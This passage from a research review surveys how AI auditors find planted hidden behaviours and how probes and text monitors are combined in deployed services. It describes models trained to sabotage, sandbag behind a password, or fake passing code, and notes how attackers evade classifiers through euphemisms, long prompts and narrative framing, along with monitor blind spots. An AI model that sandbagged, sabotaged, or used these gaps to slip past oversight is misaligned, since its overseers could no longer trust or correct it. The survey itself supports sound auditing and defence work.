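| Chat and varied text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied reply openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and a simple version of any of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a passage without the usual chat format. The user-message tool has the target write what a user might say, and the reply-opening tool forces its answer to begin with chosen words. In the three successful versions, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts, ran them all and returned the results together. With the simple versions, the agent had to write each prompt itself, and it did no better than with chat alone. These tools don't need access to the target's internals, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives.

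The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which alters activations while the model writes. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering, meant to make a model more truthful, scored 11 percentage points below chat alone, and the other four averaged about 51%. But varied text completion reached 86.6% on the same models, perhaps because it prompts them to write text like the documents they learned their behaviour from.

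On conversation-trained models with the milder secrecy training, the white-box tools averaged 34.4%, almost the same as chat at 33.5%. With the stricter training, they did worse than chat by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Black-box tools also did poorly on this last group, the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points and nine of the twelve did worse.

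The scoring was lenient, since it allowed the agent ten guesses and did not penalise wrong ones. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need to know that rate too.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and had a language model judge whether its output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test did not help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

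Sometimes the agent did not use the tool at all, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion. In other cases, it used the tool instead of better methods. Petri, an automated tester, supplied summaries of 50 conversations with each target. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many pursued suspicions from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have.

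The agent also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One planted behaviour was to write code that passed the given test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for faked solutions.

When evidence from a model's internals did help, other tools could sometimes provide it too. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either varied text completion or varied reply openings. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. With the user-message tool, the agent discovered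 the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Agents can lose black-box evidence in the same way. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Averages can hide rare misconduct because, for example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 3, the average is only 3.07. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours,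 without examining any activations. This audit was easier than AuditBench because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to conceal an ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included models that were not sandbagging so that false accusations would count as errors. A red team prepared five models for a practice game and five for the final. In each set, two models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A single blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

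The practice models were simple. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no innocent model. For the final round, the red team trained Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter model, to imitate a real 8-billion-parameter model so that its mistakes would look natural. Another sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on security puzzles that required tools. Two of the three innocent models had odd habits, such as using double negatives or suddenly switching languages, which the red team hoped would look suspicious.

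The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and apply deception probes. It then had another 80, in which it could also train the models. Its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
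| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

The rules counted a detection as successful only if the estimate was at least 90%, which may have encouraged the team to exaggerate. Even so, the team was right about only one of the five models before training, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because its highest estimate was for a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

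The team had relied mainly on prompts to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. It expected a sandbagging model's score to rise sharply when given the right prompt. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved just as much, even when the added text was irrelevant. Another model, Yew, was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team found its ordinary mistakes suspicious because it expected a larger model to do better.

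The probes gave better evidence about Cedar, with high deception scores across many tests, but the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. The probes also responded to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended, and the blue team had no reliable way to subtract this effect. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared with a larger set. The audit paired internal and behavioural evidence, but the auditors had no sound rule for deciding which to believe when they conflicted.

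Training was the most useful method while the team was blind. The team trained a model on one correct solution from a stronger model and measured how much its score rose on the whole test. Cedar improved greatly, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles, where a later attempt raised the score by about 35 percentage points. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained ten points on a science test, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. The method needs white-box access but does not require interpreting the model's internals.

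After learning the answers, the researchers tried other techniques. Sparse autoencoders found some suspicious features, new probes trained to detect sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes, and adding noise to the activations sometimes restored hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that these successes are not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. A method that ranks five models at random has a one-in-ten chance of putting both sandbaggers at the top. If researchers who know the answers try ten independent settings of such a method, there is a 65% chance that at least one does so. Ten models and one blue team are also too few to estimate detection rates reliably.

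### Planted and natural behaviours

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An agent read conversations showing such behaviours and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. None of the interpretability tools tested (activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders) improved its predictions. This is unlikely to be because the agent was weak, since the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results with two other leading models.

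Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves ideas in a model's activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is often in the prompt itself. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown behaviour, so this result does not show that the tools would fail in every audit of a natural fault.

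The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the versions of each quirk for strength. The tools still found the same quirk much more easily in some versions than in others, and the ranking of versions by ease of detection usually changed with the quirk, the tool or the underlying model. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. The best results generally came from comparing a model with its original version, which an auditor of a new commercial model may not have.

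In AuditBench, changing the secrecy training turned the white-box tools from a modest help into a hindrance. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a dangerous behaviour would arise naturally, so the ranking of tools may not hold for real audits.

Training can also leave side effects or fail to plant a behaviour firmly. An error in AuditBench's strict secrecy training taught some models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, a model with no planted behaviour. Only seven showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and much more often than Qwen3-14B did. If a model rarely shows a behaviour,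 an auditor's failure to find it may reveal little about the auditor's tools.

### One added tool as a test of pairing

AuditBench measured what a single tool adds to chat. No run combined an activation oracle with varied text completion, so the results don't show whether the two together would beat 58%. A second tool might expose other behaviours, but it would also take up some of the agent's limited attention, as Petri's summaries did.

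Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, came closer to testing a combination. They audited 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, each trained to show a bias when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Their auditing agent could question the model and read its reasoning, and in some runs it could also use a white-box tool in two of its 15 turns. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding an age bias. Without these tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias.

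## Combined monitors in deployed language models

For a monitor in a live service, cost and speed matter as much as accuracy. Running a second, equally capable language model over every exchange could double the cost of the service. A probe costs far less because it reuses activations the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a text monitor, takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

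A probe can therefore be useful as a low-compute first stage of a cascade even when the activations it reads add little information beyond the transcript, as in some of the controlled comparisons.

### Screening for rare harm

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A text monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, applied to every exchange, would flag 900 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be correct.

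If a probe that catches 95% of harmful exchanges at the same false-positive rate screens the traffic first, it passes on 950 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so the text monitor reads only 1% of the traffic. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the text monitor flags 855 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Almost half of these alarms are correct, and reviewers have about 1,900 cases to examine instead of 100,000.

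The improvement depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the text monitor confirms all of the probe's false alarms, the cascade will still save computing power, but its alarms will be no more reliable than those of the text monitor alone.

The operator could instead accept an alarm from either monitor. That catches more harm but produces far more false alarms, and the text monitor has to read nearly everything again:

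| Rule | Errors | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag | Independent | 855 | about 1,000 |
| Both must flag | The same | 900 | about 100,000 |
| Either may flag | Independent | 995 | about 199,000 |
| Either may flag | The same | 950 | about 100,000 |

A cascade cannot catch harmful exchanges that its first stage misses, because the text monitor never receives them. Operators can reduce these misses by setting the probe's threshold low. The extra false alarms use computing power, but they interrupt users only if the text monitor also flags the exchange.

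Some cascades have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for the company's internal traffic, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response.

### A cascade for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested cascades on conversations where a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and then tested the probes on six other datasets, most of which contained text from real people.

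The cascade ranked the conversations by probe score and sent those closest to the median, where the probe was least certain, to a text monitor. It averaged the probe's and text monitor's scores for these conversations and used the probe's score alone for the rest. When the text monitor was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it only 40% of the conversations was enough to match the AUROC of running it on all of them.

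Combining the probe with a text monitor worked better than using either alone, except when the text monitor was a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, which used the most compute. In that case, the cascade came close to the text monitor's AUROC with much less compute. Adding a one-billion-parameter text monitor improved the probe's results even though that monitor was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors.

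McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the median exchange is an ordinary, harmless one, and an operator would need to send the text monitor the highest-scoring exchanges rather than those near the median.

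The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, matching text monitors that needed about a million times as much computing power. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither kind of monitor should be used alone where a false alarm would affect users, but that a probe could be a useful first filter.

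Some of the probe's mistakes came from superficial features of the text. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A text monitor could correct that mistake. The probe can also give a harmful request a low score because it follows something innocuous, and the text monitor might then never receive it. One such prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

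### From a score to an alarm

A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch few harmful cases, because AUROC counts all pairs of harmful and harmless cases equally, while an alarm depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. Suppose 6% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 94% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold low enough to catch a harmful case also flags at least 6% of harmless ones. An operator who can tolerate flagging only 5% of harmless cases will catch nothing, much as happened with the AgentDojo monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92.

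The probe with the highest AUROC may therefore be the wrong one to choose. Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to focus on false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow 10% false positives, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt at the 5% threshold reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

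Gao also compared pairs of monitors with each monitor alone, using thresholds fixed in advance. On high-stakes inputs from McKenzie and colleagues' research, a monitor based on the words in the text caught 38% of cases at the 5% setting, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. All three had false alarm rates below 1%. At the 10% setting, the pair caught 74% and the text monitor caught 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

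On AgentDojo, pairing the text monitor with a probe did not help. The text monitor was stronger in this test because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. At the 10% setting, the text monitor alone caught the same bad cases as the pair, with the same false-alarm rate. Its strength may not be the reason, since the tasks also differ in other ways. Still, a gain over a weak text monitor is poor evidence that a probe would improve a good one.

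A monitor's false-alarm rate can also be much higher for one group than it is overall. At the 5% setting, the AgentDojo text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. A monitor for biological weapons might similarly flag few harmless conversations overall but a large share of those from biologists.

An operator also needs enough harmless examples to set a threshold. In a test of agents using a customer-management website, Gao had 23 independent harmless cases. Certifying a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires 29, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alarms. Counting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

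### Blocking weapons requests on Claude

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to block attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version it published in 2025 used only text monitors, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that linear probes did about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, and worked well as the first stage of a cascade.

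Another weakness of the older system was that it judged questions and answers separately. Attackers could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This made successful attacks rarer but increased the computation needed for monitoring by 50%. They then reduced the computation by using a cascade of two text classifiers, and later replaced the first of these with a probe.

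In the final system, the probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, so a positive score means the exchange is probably harmful and a negative one that it is probably harmless. If the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −1, the weighted sum is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, or about a 77% probability of harm. A confident score from one monitor can therefore outweigh mild disagreement from the other, which would be impossible if both had to flag the exchange.

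#### Training the probe

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe scores every token. If an exchange labelled harmful and one labelled harmless begin with the same harmless sentences, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for that shared opening. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, which let it treat the opening as harmless.

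The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word would not raise an alarm. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.4, which still indicates a harmless exchange. On stored attacks, the probe did best with both changes.

#### Results on live traffic and against attackers

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, so its verdicts did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, which would have been refused if the verdicts had taken effect.

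The researchers also paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
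| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-eighth as much computing power as the text-only cascade and about one-fortieth as much as the single classifier, but it refused slightly more live traffic than either.

The evidence that the combined monitor is harder to attack is weaker. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate. But if the monitor's true rate were the same as the text-only cascade's, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. In the final round, which took about 1,736 hours, no attacker got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

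#### The pair against its parts

An offline test gives better evidence about pairing. The researchers collected about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks and set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from the WildChat collection. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier. The two together did substantially better than either alone.

To test whether adding any second monitor would help, the researchers also paired the Haiku classifier with a smaller text classifier, which produced only a modest improvement. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, which suggests that the probe contributed a different signal. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the test set, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights for the probe and the Haiku classifier worked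 nearly as well.

This is strong evidence that an activation monitor can improve a text monitor at a fixed false-alarm rate. The evidence covers only one kind of harm and past attacks, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

### Attacks hidden in long Gemini prompts

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that informed this work. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

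Their main difficulty was with long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so pages of harmless code can outweigh a short attack. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Using the highest score instead would detect the attack, but in a prompt with a million tokens, harmless words have many chances to score highly. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long, ordinary prompts.

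The researchers' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. In offline tests, its errors were comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor:

| Error | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
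| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A false-positive rate of 0.7% would still mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million ordinary prompts. The researchers therefore tested a cascade with two thresholds. It uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. Unlike Anthropic's system, the cascade can raise an alarm on the probe's score alone.

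When Flash read 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower overall error than either part alone. The overall error weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The cascade could also outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Neither part protected well against determined attackers. Even Flash missed a fifth of the attacks disguised in a narrative, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

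### Locating cyber misuse in agent sessions

A software agent may mix harmless and harmful steps over hours of work. To stop it in time, a monitor has to identify the harmful step, not just a suspicious session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for this purpose at Reflection AI, which makes the language model Beam, and described it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*.

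The researchers used a language model to divide recorded sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk as harmful or harmless. The probe keeps a running summary of the session, so a command that looks routine can receive a high score if an earlier message revealed its purpose. They compared the probe with three language models that read each chunk and the text before it.

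Each monitor was set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. On the test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and Kimi K3, the best text monitor at this setting, caught 72.7%. Some of the probe's lead came from flagging more chunks overall, since it also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At a stricter setting, the probe and another text monitor, GLM-5.3 Flash, each flagged about 1.6% of harmless chunks, but the probe caught 65% of harmful chunks and GLM caught 37%. More false alarms therefore do not fully explain the probe's advantage in locating harm.

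The probe's advantage almost disappeared when the researchers measured only whether a monitor flagged a harmful session at some point. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. An operator who reviews sessions after they end would therefore gain little accuracy from the probe, while one who needs to interrupt an agent could gain much more.

The comparison favoured the probe in one respect, because the same labelling process produced its training data and the test answers. The probe could therefore learn how that process labelled borderline cases, whereas the text monitors had only a written policy. However, all three text monitors outperformed the probe on single requests at low false-positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole instead of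 monitoring it continuously.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 harmful tasks, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 still did with the probe. The attacking program received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could learn from its alarms might do better.

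The researchers measured how much the probe slowed the service, which can't be determined from an estimate of arithmetic operations. When the probe shared the four graphics processors running Beam, it reduced output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower. A probe takes little computation, but a service that holds back each word until the probe has scored it still needs extra hardware or responds more slowly.

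The main comparison scores the probe and the text monitors separately. At the same 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions in the synthetic data and 6.9% of harmless sessions recorded from deployed systems.

### Missing figures and the absence of proof

Companies can easily count how many live exchanges a monitor flags, but not how many harmful ones it misses. In the hypothetical cascade with independent errors, the monitors miss 145 harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer sampling unflagged exchanges at random would read about 69,000, on average, to find a harmful one. Researchers therefore measure detection on collections of known attacks, which may not resemble the attacks that a service receives.

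Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is the share of all live traffic that its system flagged, not a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful or how many harmful exchanges the system missed. Kramár and colleagues describe the Gemini deployment as successful but give no alarm or detection rate for it in their main results. Neither team reports how many real attacks the combined monitors stopped that a text monitor alone would have let through.

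These systems are statistical detectors and do not provide static verification. An engineer could prove that every exchange with a probe score above the threshold goes to the text classifier, but there is no proof that the score reflects what it is meant to detect. The same is true of GAVEL's detectors.
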